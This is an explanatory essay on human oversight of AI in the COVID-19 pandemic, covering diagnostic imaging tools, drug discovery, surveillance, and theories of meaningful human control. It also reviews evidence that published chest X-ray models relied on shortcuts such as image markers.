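# Human oversight of AI in pandemic response: how much human judgement must remain, and what keeps it meaningful

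## What did AI do in the COVID-19 response, and where did people stand in the decision?

Doctors in China identified COVID-19, the disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, in December 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Researchers, companies and governments turned to artificial intelligence (AI) almost at once. Most of what they built was machine learning, which is software that finds a statistical pattern in past examples, such as lung scans with a known diagnosis, and applies it to new ones. *Considerations, Good Practices, Risks and Pitfalls in Developing AI Solutions Against COVID-19* (Luccioni, Bullock and colleagues, 2020) reported more than 300 papers on this work by mid-2020, on subjects from the molecules of the virus to the spread of false rumours about it.

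Hospitals used AI to examine patients, laboratories used it to search for treatments, and authorities used it to enforce health measures such as quarantine. The usual assurance was that a person stayed in charge. Human oversight covers any arrangement in which people can monitor, question, correct or stop an AI system or its effects. This definition is broad enough to include both a radiologist who checks every scan and a minister who signs one order and never sees an output, so it helps to follow each use from the input data to the effect on a person.

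### Examining patients

When a patient arrives with a cough and a fever, the hospital takes a chest X-ray or a CT scan (computed tomography, which builds cross-sections of the body from many X-rays). A neural network, the kind of machine-learning model most common in image analysis, then marks suspicious parts of the lung, gives a yes or no for pneumonia, or gives an overall risk score. A clinician considers this result alongside the symptoms and laboratory results and decides whether to treat, isolate or discharge the patient. Other risk scores use age, medical records, vital signs and blood tests to estimate the probability of severe illness, which helps staff decide whom to test, treat or see first.

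*Artificial intelligence applications used in the clinical response to COVID-19* (Mann, Berdahl and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest inventory of these tools. It lists 66 applications used in the care of real patients. Twenty evaluated lungs, nine monitored patients for signs of deterioration, eight estimated the likelihood of infection and five predicted severity. Nearly all were decision support, which is software that advises a person who formally makes the decision.

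The clinician can step in when reading the output, and again later if the patient's condition does not fit it. If the software misses an infection, the patient goes without treatment and may infect others. A false alarm may put an uninfected patient in isolation or on a ward with infectious people. Staff can often correct these errors with a second scan, a laboratory test or another day's observation. But for five of the lung tools, one proposed benefit was to replace laboratory screening that was unavailable, so the clinician had less to check the software against.

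Some of the 66 applications are less reassuring. Twelve were symptom checkers, which used people's answers on a website or phone to give a risk assessment or advice on care. Only two offered to connect high-risk users directly to a clinician, so the person best placed to notice a mistake was often the patient, who had no medical training. Another application predicted survival after treatment, and doctors used it to prioritise COVID-19 patients for lung transplants, a decision that cannot be reversed after the operation.

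### Searching for treatments

In the search for drugs, AI systems produced lists of candidates from databases of chemical compounds, models of the virus's proteins, and published research that software had linked into a knowledge graph, a network of facts about drugs, genes and diseases. Luccioni and colleagues describe several approaches. Some groups tried drug repurposing, which meant looking for drugs approved or developed for other diseases that might treat COVID-19. This is how baricitinib, an arthritis drug, was identified. Others used machine learning to narrow down the compounds before docking, a computationally intensive simulation of how well a molecule fits a viral protein. Others had models propose new molecules with chosen properties, such as low toxicity.

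A drug candidate on an AI-generated list does not go straight to patients. Chemists have to make or buy the compound and test it, doctors have to run trials, and a regulator has to approve the result. People can reject a bad candidate at each of these steps, and they have time to do it. *Artificial Intelligence against COVID-19*, an early review (Naudé, April 2020), cites an estimate of up to 18 months for a vaccine. A wrong candidate mostly wastes money and laboratory time until it reaches trials, where participants carry the risk. But if the software ranks a good drug too low, nobody finds out, and the patients it would have helped go without it.

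Clinical trials can keep an ineffective drug out of routine care only if doctors wait for the results before prescribing it. Mann and colleagues list one AI application that predicted patients' response to hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors gave to COVID-19 patients early in the pandemic and that later failed in large trials. Correctly predicting which patients will respond best is of little use if the drug does not work.

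### Enforcing health measures

Infrared cameras at Chinese airports and railway stations measured the temperature of passing crowds, sometimes with face recognition that could identify anyone with a fever. Naudé reports that the cameras could screen 200 people a minute and raised an alarm at 37.3 °C. He also cites a press account that people who broke a quarantine order got a call from the authorities, presumably after face recognition had tracked them. An American start-up offered software that detected social distancing breaches on camera and sent a warning.

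A thermal camera takes an image and raises an alarm, and a guard then orders the person to stop. These cameras work poorly on people who wear glasses, and a fever can have many causes. How much this matters depends on the camera's sensitivity, which is the share of true cases that a test flags, and its specificity, which is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 travellers have COVID-19, and the camera has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, which is generous because many infected people have no fever. The camera flags 90 of the infected travellers and 495 of the other 9,900, so about 85 per cent of the 585 people whom the guards stop do not have the disease. On a ward where 100 of 200 patients are infected, the same percentages would make 90 of 95 flags correct. A guard therefore needs to know how common the disease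 is among travellers at the station to judge how likely an alarm is to be right.

An official can check an alarm with a proper thermometer, a laboratory test or a question before anyone is ordered into quarantine. If nobody does, a traveller flagged by mistake can lose days and wages, even if a negative test later ends the quarantine. A missed case can harm strangers whom the traveller goes on to infect.

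Contact-tracing apps involved even less human judgement. A phone detects nearby phones over Bluetooth, and its owner may later get a message to stay at home. According to HealthITAnalytics' *Training, Privacy Key to Artificial Intelligence Use Post-COVID*, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) accepted in a report that the apps could detect such encounters but found very little research on whether the results were medically useful. The AAAS wanted the real rates of false alarms and missed contacts to be public before anyone introduced such an app.

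Medical and enforcement uses of AI also overlapped. Mann and colleagues found lung-evaluation tools in quarantine centres as well as hospitals, and one in border facilities and prisons. The same score that starts treatment in one place can be used to confine someone or refuse them entry in another.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Writers on oversight distinguish three positions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. Luccioni and colleagues report that some tools for analysing lung images were approved for hospital use as human-in-the-loop systems for radiologists. Part of the appeal is that AI can save radiologists' time, a finding Naudé cites from an early survey, *Mapping the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Applications against COVID-19* (2020) by Bullock, Luccioni and colleagues. But radiologists who spend less time on an image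 may also check it less closely.

A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. The deterioration monitors come close to this. One estimated breathing and heart rate from a sensor under the mattress, and clinicians used such signals to decide whether a patient needed more care. The label fits a little loosely because clinicians still made that decision themselves, but nobody approved each reading or reviewed the hours in which the monitor raised no alarm.

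A human in command decides whether, where and for how long to use a system. The Israeli government made such a decision when it approved cyber-monitoring by its security services to identify and quarantine people who might be infected, a case Naudé calls extreme. This kind of decision settles very little about how individuals are treated, because a government that has approved monitoring can still require an official to review every quarantine order or let the orders go out unread.

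A person who is well placed to check an AI's output may still check it poorly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, as when a doctor sends home a breathless patient because the software found the scan clear. Under-reliance is rejecting output that is correct. Efforts to reduce one can increase the other. For example, a hospital that constantly warns its staff about false alarms may teach them to ignore the real ones.

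### How much of it was really used

AI contributed less to the COVID-19 response than one might expect from the number of papers. Naudé concluded in April 2020 that AI had not yet made a real difference against COVID-19, and Bullock and colleagues judged that very few of the systems they surveyed were operationally mature. Luccioni and colleagues found that few of the drug-search projects had reached formal evaluation, partly because researchers without a larger organisation behind them could not afford to make and test the compounds. Most of the imaging papers they reviewed had no plan for fitting the tool into a clinic's work.

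Naudé expected one exception, the use of AI for social control. He thought this was more likely than diagnosis in the short term because diagnostic models lacked training data on the new disease, while a camera that recognises faces or measures distance does not need such data. If he was right, technical obstacles were lowest where a mistake could deprive people of their freedom.

The inventory by Mann and colleagues, based on searches in December 2021, shows that hospitals and other providers used some AI applications in the care of hundreds of thousands of patients, while the use of others was small or unknown. The team found studies supporting 39 of the 66 applications, but few of the studies were independent, and no clinical trial had tested whether an application improved patients' health. The inventory set a low bar by counting any documented use, but it probably missed some applications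 because the team screened only documents in English. It also leaves out drug development and public health policy. *Artificial Intelligence in the COVID-19 Response*, a wider report by the same team (Mann, Berdahl and colleagues), covers public health and describes adoption as growing but modest.

The claim that clinicians effectively oversaw AI during COVID-19 is hard to confirm or refute because nobody ran trials comparing patient outcomes with and without the software and its reviewers.

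Outbreak detection has since become more routine. In October 2025 the WHO released version 2.0 of its Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources system, which collects news and other public reports and uses AI to help sort them. Analysts still decide which signals deserve a closer look.

### What a pandemic changes

Oversight is difficult in an ordinary hospital, and a pandemic makes it harder, partly because there is little data on a new disease. Naudé mentions a model for the risk of death built on 29 patients, and another that predicted acute respiratory distress with 80 per cent accuracy from a sample of 53. Even if all 53 patients counted towards that figure, sampling error alone would be about 11 percentage points either way, and patients elsewhere may not resemble those of the two Chinese hospitals in the study. A radiologist who has seen a dozen cases also has little experience to check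 the software against. Luccioni and colleagues concluded that, at that stage, developers should build systems that support human decisions rather than ones that go from raw data to a decision without a person. This seems sensible, though it assumes that the person has something to add. According to *Does "AI" stand for augmenting inequality in the era of covid-19 healthcare?* (2021), that depends partly on being alert to possible bias in the output and understanding how far a statistical result generalises.

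Sparing personnel was a proposed benefit of eight of the 20 lung tools, which means that hospitals wanted the software because they were short of the people who were supposed to check it. Similarly, when lockdowns kept human moderators away from work, YouTube relied more on AI to remove false content, and reportedly admitted that this was error-prone.

According to the AAAS, the speed of development made oversight challenging, if not impossible. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* warned of tools that nobody had fully vetted and of others approved for an earlier purpose but now used against COVID-19.

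Finally, emergency powers change what a government may do with an AI system's output. In an epidemic, a state may be able to track the phones of healthy people when it normally could not. Venkatasubramanian (2020) points to a proposal by Sekalala and colleagues that countries test whether digital surveillance is necessary and proportionate under the Siracusa Principles, an international standard for when a state may limit rights. Naudé worried about what happens after the outbreak, when governments still have the cameras and the data.

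### What Naudé left open

Naudé's remedy was "rigorous human-AI interaction" alongside a balance between privacy and public health. The phrase appears in the abstract of *Artificial intelligence vs COVID-19* (Naudé, 2020), the journal version of his review, but the body of the article never takes it up and barely discusses what people should do with the output of the systems it surveys.

The longer discussion paper goes further, mainly in its account of the first alarms. On 30 December 2019 HealthMap, an AI-based system at Boston Children's Hospital, flagged the outbreak in Wuhan about 30 minutes before a scientist at the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases issued an alert. But HealthMap rated the event's significance as very low, and it took people who knew the context to recognise the threat. BlueDot, a Canadian system that became famous for its own warning a day later, also depended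 on people to evaluate and interpret its output, as its founder explained. Naudé adds that filtering noisy data and adjusting algorithms take human common sense, and that the human role in steering AI is "perhaps even more important than ever".

That is a good argument for involving people, but it does not explain what they must be able to know, decide and change for a human to be in charge. The scientists who read the first alerts had expert knowledge, their own sources and the freedom to disagree with the machine's output. A guard at a railway station with 585 flagged travellers has none of these, and a doctor at the end of a night shift may have the knowledge but not the time. Naudé does not say which of these conditions make the interaction rigorous, or whether a scan, a drug candidate and a quarantine order require the same ones.

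## What makes human oversight meaningful rather than nominal?

In a hypothetical case, a doctor on a night shift has one minute to confirm or reject an AI system's reading of each lung scan. The software labels the scan of a feverish, breathless patient "no pneumonia". The doctor glances at the image and presses "confirm", and a porter takes the patient to a ward with uninfected people. This meets the definition of a human in the loop, because nothing took effect until a person approved it, but it is less clear that the doctor controlled anything. If she would have pressed "confirm" whatever the image showed, a fully automatic system would have treated the patient no worse.

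Meaningful human control may be missing here. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and, according to *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), the British organisation Article 36 brought it to prominence from 2013. Its campaigners held that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without a clear awareness of the situation, does not really control the weapon. Many states adopted the phrase, partly because they could support it without banning every autonomous weapon or agreeing on what "autonomy" means. They also did not have to define "meaningful" to support it.

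### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offered a philosophical theory to fill that gap. They argued that being in the loop is not enough, because a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the more important parts, or may lack the information to use her influence well. The doctor can change one label, but not how much evidence the software needs before it reports pneumonia, how many scans she gets per hour, or which ward takes the patients.

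Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of meaningful human control builds on Fischer and Ravizza's work on moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it would have responded to strong reasons to act differently and was their own rather than, for example, the result of manipulation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act. This gives them two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

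Tracking means that the people and machines together respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of human beings. For the facts, the theory borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief is knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false, and would still have held it in other circumstances in which it was true. Applied to the lung software, this gives two requirements:

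- If the patient had pneumonia, the software would report pneumonia.
- If the patient did not have pneumonia, the software would not report it.

The requirements of tracking look like sensitivity and specificity, but a hospital measures those only on the patients it happens to test, while tracking also covers circumstances that did not arise in the test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but it did so by detecting the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany what it is meant to detect in its training data. Software that reads lung images could likewise rely on a hospital's marker on the image, and a doctor could hardly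 discover this in a minute. Since machine learning deals in probabilities, the theory requires only that reliability exceed a reasonable threshold.

The system's behaviour must also change when people's reasons change. When an isolation ward is nearly full, a false alarm can take a bed from an infected patient, so the hospital may want stronger evidence before it isolates someone. If nobody can adjust the software, it will keep sorting patients by the hospital's old priorities. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study with physicians, highlights a practical difficulty: someone has to decide whose moral reasons count before a system can follow them.

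Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the reasons a system tracks to be those of designers or lawmakers rather than the person at the screen. So if the software reliably follows sound rules that the hospital has set, the arrangement could satisfy their tracking condition even if the doctor never looks at a scan. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends.

Tracing means that an outcome leads back to at least one person who designed or used the system and properly understood what it could do and what was morally at stake. That person need not have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when the car crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. A pilot should check before take-off whether the cockpit's automatic systems will let him do his duty. If he skips the check and then cannot avoid a collision,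 he is responsible for that omission, but if the engineers made an error that he could not have found, they are responsible.

If the doctor agreed to one minute per scan knowing that was too short to read one, she bears some of the responsibility. If management imposed the limit, management bears most of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an example in which a captain makes a man called Jim choose which prisoner will be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. On the view they cite, responsibility traces to the captain because he set up the choice. A manager who gives a doctor two buttons and sixty seconds has also set up a choice. If nobody understood that the software relied on a hospital's marker, responsibility cannot be traced to anyone, even if many people signed the forms.

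### Four properties for engineers

Engineers cannot work out what to build from tracking and tracing alone, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) derives four properties from them that are more practical.

The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain". Engineers specify the roads and weather in which an automated car may drive itself, and the moral version also specifies what people ought to use the system for. For example, a hospital might allow the lung software to sort the queue of scans from adult patients but not to decide who gets a ventilator.

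People and AI should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. The paper's example of a mismatch is a car whose driver believes the automation has control, while the automation is set to leave control to the driver. The doctor would make a similar mistake if she took "no pneumonia" to mean "not infected", because the software may have learned to recognise only pneumonia.

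Responsibility should match what a person is able and allowed to do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule that amounts to

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

The doctor can reject any reading, but she has only a minute to look at each one and is still fully responsible for the diagnosis, so her responsibility exceeds her ability to check. The hospital could fix this by giving her more time or by holding her responsible for less.

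Finally, what the AI does should be explicitly linked to the decisions of people who know that they are morally responsible. Besides a log of the doctor's name and the time of her click, an investigator would need to be able to find out who set the software's threshold, who approved it for night shifts and what the doctor had on her screen. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

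The team identified these four properties through structured brainstorming among engineers, philosophers and designers, and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software. They did not test whether systems with these properties cause less harm.

### The person on duty

Both accounts spread control over a chain of people, but the patient whose pneumonia was missed may mainly want to know whether the doctor could have caught the error. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the individual overseer. They treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

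Causal power is the overseer's ability to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores what the overseer does. The doctor's "reject" button is a pseudo-option if the porter moves the patient before her rejection reaches anyone.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would lead to. The doctor needs to know the patient's symptoms and have some idea of which scans the software tends to misread, though her knowledge need not be perfect. Time pressure makes this harder, and so does seeing the software's label first, because it can draw her attention to whatever agrees with it.

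Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Having to act quickly does not remove it by itself, since Sterz and colleagues count a worker who presses a stop button within a split second as acting with self-control. So the one-minute limit does not automatically make the doctor's review nominal. An experienced radiologist may need only seconds to recognise an obvious pneumonia, but the limit becomes a problem when the pneumonia is faint.

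An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. A doctor whose bonus depends on the number of scans she clears has a conflict of roles. Accountability can also backfire: if she has to write a report whenever she rejects the AI's reading but not when she confirms it, she may confirm readings she doubts.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, which gives them the formula

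effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions.

By this standard, a doctor who had no chance to recognise the error is not morally to blame for it, even if the hospital's rules name her as the decision-maker. The standard does not settle her legal position, and Sterz and colleagues caution against reading it that way. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough in a given setting, which a hospital with too few doctors would need to know.

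Some of these conditions depend on the job as much as on the person. A doctor who confirms one scan a minute confirms 480 in eight hours. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and the psychology of work. It links self-control to stimulating tasks and autonomy, and suggests that a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

The accounts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same night shift. If an exhausted doctor supervises reliable software that follows rules the hospital understands, the tracking and tracing conditions may be met even though the doctor is an ineffective overseer. An alert doctor with enough time, however, may catch the errors of software that tracks the wrong feature, so that the two together respond to the facts even though the software alone does not.

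### How the term is used in health care

Most writers on health care who use the phrase "meaningful human control" do not say what they mean by it. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) reviewed 42 publications from 2016 to 2021 and coded 168 passages for details such as who has control, when and for what purpose. In every category, most passages left the answer unspecified (between 103 and 161 of the 168). Only eight of the 42 publications mentioned tracking and tracing. Clinicians were named as the people in control 25 times and patients five times. There was almost no discussion of who should check afterwards whether there had been any control.

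Hille and colleagues searched mainly for the exact phrase, so they would have missed work that discusses the same problem under the name "human oversight". Their result shows how loosely authors use the phrase, but it is little evidence of how carefully hospitals supervise their software.

A few publications in the review are more specific. One, on surgical robots, excludes "perfunctory validation", in which a person lacks the time and the grounds for an informed judgement. Another, on apps that diagnose COVID-19, calls for a person, ideally a health professional, who can analyse the factors behind a result and then override it or refer it to a specialist. The doctor with one minute per scan probably could not meet either standard.

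Hille and colleagues propose dividing oversight into enabling, exercising and evaluating control. For the lung scan, lawmakers, the manufacturer and the hospital enable control by providing for time, information and a working way to reject the software's reading. The doctor exercises control over each patient's case. Someone else then evaluates it, for example by counting how many of the software's errors she caught. These stages are meant to repeat, so if an audit finds that she never rejects a reading, the hospital should reconsider the one-minute limit.

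They also warn of a "labelling gap", in which people treat meaningful human control as proof that using a system is justified. For example, a well-informed doctor may fully control software that the hospital should never have bought.

### What the control is for

Hille and colleagues found no stated purpose for the control in 124 of the 168 passages. This omission is serious because the purpose determines where in the process a person should be involved and what she needs to know.

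If the purpose of human oversight is safety, the person should work wherever she prevents the most harm, and only evidence can show where that is. It may be at the screen, in a laboratory that tests the software before the hospital installs it, or at a desk that receives only the doubtful scans.

If the purpose of oversight is responsibility, someone must be answerable and must have understood enough for this to be fair. A medical director who studied the software and approved its use could fill that role without seeing any scans. Giving the role to someone powerless may not even make them feel responsible. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed in a simulation. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This result fits the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, although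 the experiment measured what people felt, not what they were responsible for.

If the purpose is dignity, a person should consider a patient's case before something serious happens to her. That person has to review the case late in the process and be close to the patient, and a good safety record is no substitute. Patients may also want control of their own, so they need an explanation and a chance to refuse or object. Sometimes an authority only wants the public to see that a person is involved. Appearance is enough for that purpose, but the authority should say openly that it is offering nothing more.

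Oversight can serve some of these purposes without serving others. Suppose that the software misreads 60 of 1,000 scans, and that the doctor corrects 20 of these errors but also wrongly overrules 20 correct readings. There are still 60 errors, so if all errors are equally harmful, her review has not made patients safer. It may still have had some value for patients if she listened to them, considered their cases and could explain her decisions. Whether this is worth her time while other patients wait is a moral question that cannot be answered from accuracy figures. Abbink and colleagues describe one view that it is wrong to remove people from decisions that affect individual rights, and another that there may be a duty to replace them wherever machines protect people better. One publication in the review by Hille and colleagues takes the second view for some emergencies, in which a surgical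 robot might have to act without human control for the patient's good.

Having a doctor press "confirm" after a minute is hard to defend even on grounds of dignity, because the doctor has never met the patient and could not tell her why she was sent to that ward.

### Is "human in the loop" an empty label?

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" often obscures what the person does and, like greenwashing, can make a system sound safe. Part of the objection is to the metaphor. In a robotic loop, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to a motor, and the sensors register the effect. Diagnostic software usually has no such return path. The patient goes to a ward, and the doctor may never learn that the reading was wrong, so she can't learn when to distrust the software. In everyday speech, a person who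 is "in the loop" is merely informed, so a hospital that uses the phrase can suggest control when it provides only information.

Wilson and colleagues also cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They take up Green's (2022) argument that rules requiring human oversight create a loophole, since a public agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid blame for the harm by pointing to the person who reviews its output. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the related point that involving a person guarantees little when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. Human experts also often have to catch the mistakes of systems that were built to outperform them.

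This criticism applies to the pandemic. Some of the lung-imaging tools that Luccioni and colleagues described were approved as human-in-the-loop systems. That label shows that a radiologist was involved, but not how long she had or how often she disagreed. However, Wilson and colleagues' argument is about language, and they do not count how many systems with the label lack real oversight. They plan to survey and observe the people who do this work. Until someone has done so, the label should not count as evidence for or against human control.

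Defenders of oversight concede much of this. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed, with cases in which operators did find the machine's errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and leave people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. They propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a click that changes nothing would not count as effective oversight, even if a hospital called it that.

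They also argue that oversight should not depend on one person at a screen. In their example, software looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist or emergency clinician reviews what it flags, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for drift, a change in the software's performance over time. A compliance officer can demand that the developers retrain the software. A hospital with lung software could divide the work in the same way, so that the doctor's minute of review is not its only safeguard.

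This is a good reply if the auditors themselves have time and authority. Otherwise the hospital has only added more nominal reviewers. Audits also take days or weeks, so they protect future patients better than the one already on the wrong ward. Gaube and colleagues, who developed their framework at a research seminar in 2025, say the conditions for effective oversight are still not understood.

### Questions to ask of any arrangement

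The following questions combine these accounts. Nobody has tested them as a checklist, and they are only useful once the people in charge have said what the review is for.

- Knowledge: does the reviewer know enough about the case, and about where the system tends to fail, to recognise a wrong result?
- Time: is there enough time for a difficult case as well as an easy one, and is the reviewer alert enough to use it?
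- Authority: can the reviewer change or stop the result before it affects someone, and can anyone change the system itself?
- Independence: can the reviewer form a judgement without first seeing the machine's, and disagree without extra work or a penalty?
- Answerability: who has to explain the result to the person affected, did they have the understanding and power to prevent a mistake, and who checks whether the review makes any difference?

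## How much must a clinician still judge when AI reads a scan or scores a patient?

Several people work on a lung scan before it changes a patient's treatment, and COVID-19 software took over only part of that work. A typical hospital divided the work between people and software roughly as follows.

| Step | What the software did | What people still had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the scan | Usually nothing | Whether a scan would help this patient |
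| Taking the image | Nothing | How to position the patient and from which side to take the X-ray |
| Producing an output | Gave a label, a probability or a percentage of affected lung | How high a score should count as positive |
| Reading | Marked suspicious areas | Whether the marks show disease, and what the software overlooked |
| Diagnosis | Usually nothing | How the scan fits the symptoms, exposure and laboratory test |
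| Treatment | Sometimes gave a risk score | Whether to treat, isolate, transfer or discharge the patient |

Most imaging software used only the image, but the doctor making the diagnosis had much more information. She could ask how long the patient had been breathless and whether anyone at home was ill, and she could order RT-PCR, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material.

This extra knowledge matters a lot when the picture is weak evidence. In *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence*, an algorithm correctly identified 65.1 per cent of infected patients and 65.0 per cent of uninfected ones from chest X-rays. Radiologists did slightly worse, with 60.9 and 60.0 per cent. A positive result from this algorithm changes the odds of infection by the following rule:

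odds after = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = odds before × 0.651 / 0.350 ≈ odds before × 1.86.

Suppose a doctor judges from symptoms and exposure that one patient has a 50 per cent probability of infection and another has a 10 per cent probability. If the algorithm labels both patients positive, the probabilities rise to about 65 and 17 per cent, assuming its error rates are the same for both. The doctor still has good reason to treat them differently, even though their labels are the same. If she takes the label as the diagnosis, she ignores the symptoms and exposure, which are most of her evidence.

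### Why hospitals could not rely on the published models

Many papers reported far better results than this. Papers on X-ray diagnosis that used two popular types of neural network claimed accuracies of 88 to 99 per cent. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, examined whether such claims were reliable. They looked for papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described new models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans.

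The search returned 2,212 papers. Screening by title and abstract left 415, and screening by full text left 319. Pairs of reviewers, usually a clinician and a non-clinician, then checked whether each paper described its method well enough for someone else to reproduce it. Papers on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) had to meet eight mandatory items from a reporting checklist. Papers on older methods had to score at least 6 out of 36 points on a quality scale. 61 papers passed, or 62 in the later journal version.

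Of the 215 deep-learning papers that failed, 132 did not properly explain how the final model was chosen, and 125 did not properly explain how the images were prepared. Without these details, a hospital can hardly judge where a model might fail.

The 61 remaining papers had other problems. Roberts and colleagues found a high risk of bias, meaning that the study's design could make its results misleading, in 54 of them and an unclear risk in the other seven. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use. The main reasons were these:

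- Sixteen papers took their comparison cases from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A model could do well on these data by telling adults from children.
- Anyone could upload images to many of the public collections, so nobody could be sure that the patients labelled as infected really were.
- Some collections combined others that already overlapped. Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein" datasets. A developer who used one could test a model on images from its own training data without knowing it.
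- Forty-seven papers tested their model only on data from the source that had supplied the training data.

Some papers also compared their software with RT-PCR, the laboratory test for infection. But if RT-PCR results were used as the correct answers, the software could score no better than RT-PCR, even if it detected infections that the test had missed.

The review covers only research papers, and hospitals may have used commercial products that no paper had described. Roberts and colleagues also acknowledge that their documentation check excluded several high-quality papers from leading journals. So some of the models may have been good, but a hospital in late 2020 could not have identified them from the literature.

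### Right for the wrong reason

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) give reason to doubt that a radiologist can catch a bad model by looking carefully at each image. They built models using the methods of recent papers and then investigated what the models had learned.

The first dataset combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 X-rays from an American hospital, none of which showed COVID-19 patients. Every difference between the two sources was therefore also a difference between infected and uninfected patients. Models trained on this dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. Performance also dropped sharply when models were trained on the Spanish images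 and tested on the first dataset, although the Spanish images of infected and uninfected patients came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted the small letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the left or right side. These letters differed in style between the sources.

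A highlighted letter could be a coincidence, so DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the letter markers affected a model's predictions. They swapped the markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The predicted odds of infection rose for the image given the marker typical of COVID-19 images and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. In another test, they moved the collarbone region to the top edge of the image, and the predicted odds rose again, although neither test changed the patients' lungs.

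DeGrave and colleagues also considered other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models did no better at new hospitals, and the drop persisted when the team counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. This is good evidence for shortcut learning in models built this way, though the team did not examine the commercial software that hospitals had installed.

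A radiologist who receives one of these X-rays, with slightly hazy lungs and a score of 90 per cent, cannot tell from the image and the score whether the haze or the letter produced the result. More time would not help her, and if the patient turns out to be infected, she may trust the software more. A saliency map might reveal the problem, but a map that highlights the lungs does not rule out that the letter also mattered. To find the fault, someone has to alter images systematically or compare results across many patients and hospitals, preferably before the hospital buys the software. On the ward, the radiologist's best protection is evidence that does not depend on the image, such as a swab or the patient's history.

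Even a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If more men than women are infected at two hospitals, a model that partly relies on sex will look accurate at both. Beam direction can mislead in a similar way, because radiographers often X-ray very sick, immobile patients from the front instead of the back. Roberts and colleagues warn that a model may associate this view with severe disease.

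Careful work on the data seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for specific shortcuts and found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in the three collections that medical professionals curated. More images alone may not fix the problem, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. The paper offers software that checks for such problems before training and selects images for people to inspect.

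### Radiologists with and without AI

Several studies measured whether AI made radiologists better at recognising COVID-19. In the clearest of them, Bai and colleagues collected CT scans of 521 patients with COVID-19 and 665 with other pneumonias. Six radiologists with at least ten years of experience read a test set twice, first alone and then with an AI model's prediction. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*, their accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent. The model alone reached 96 per cent.

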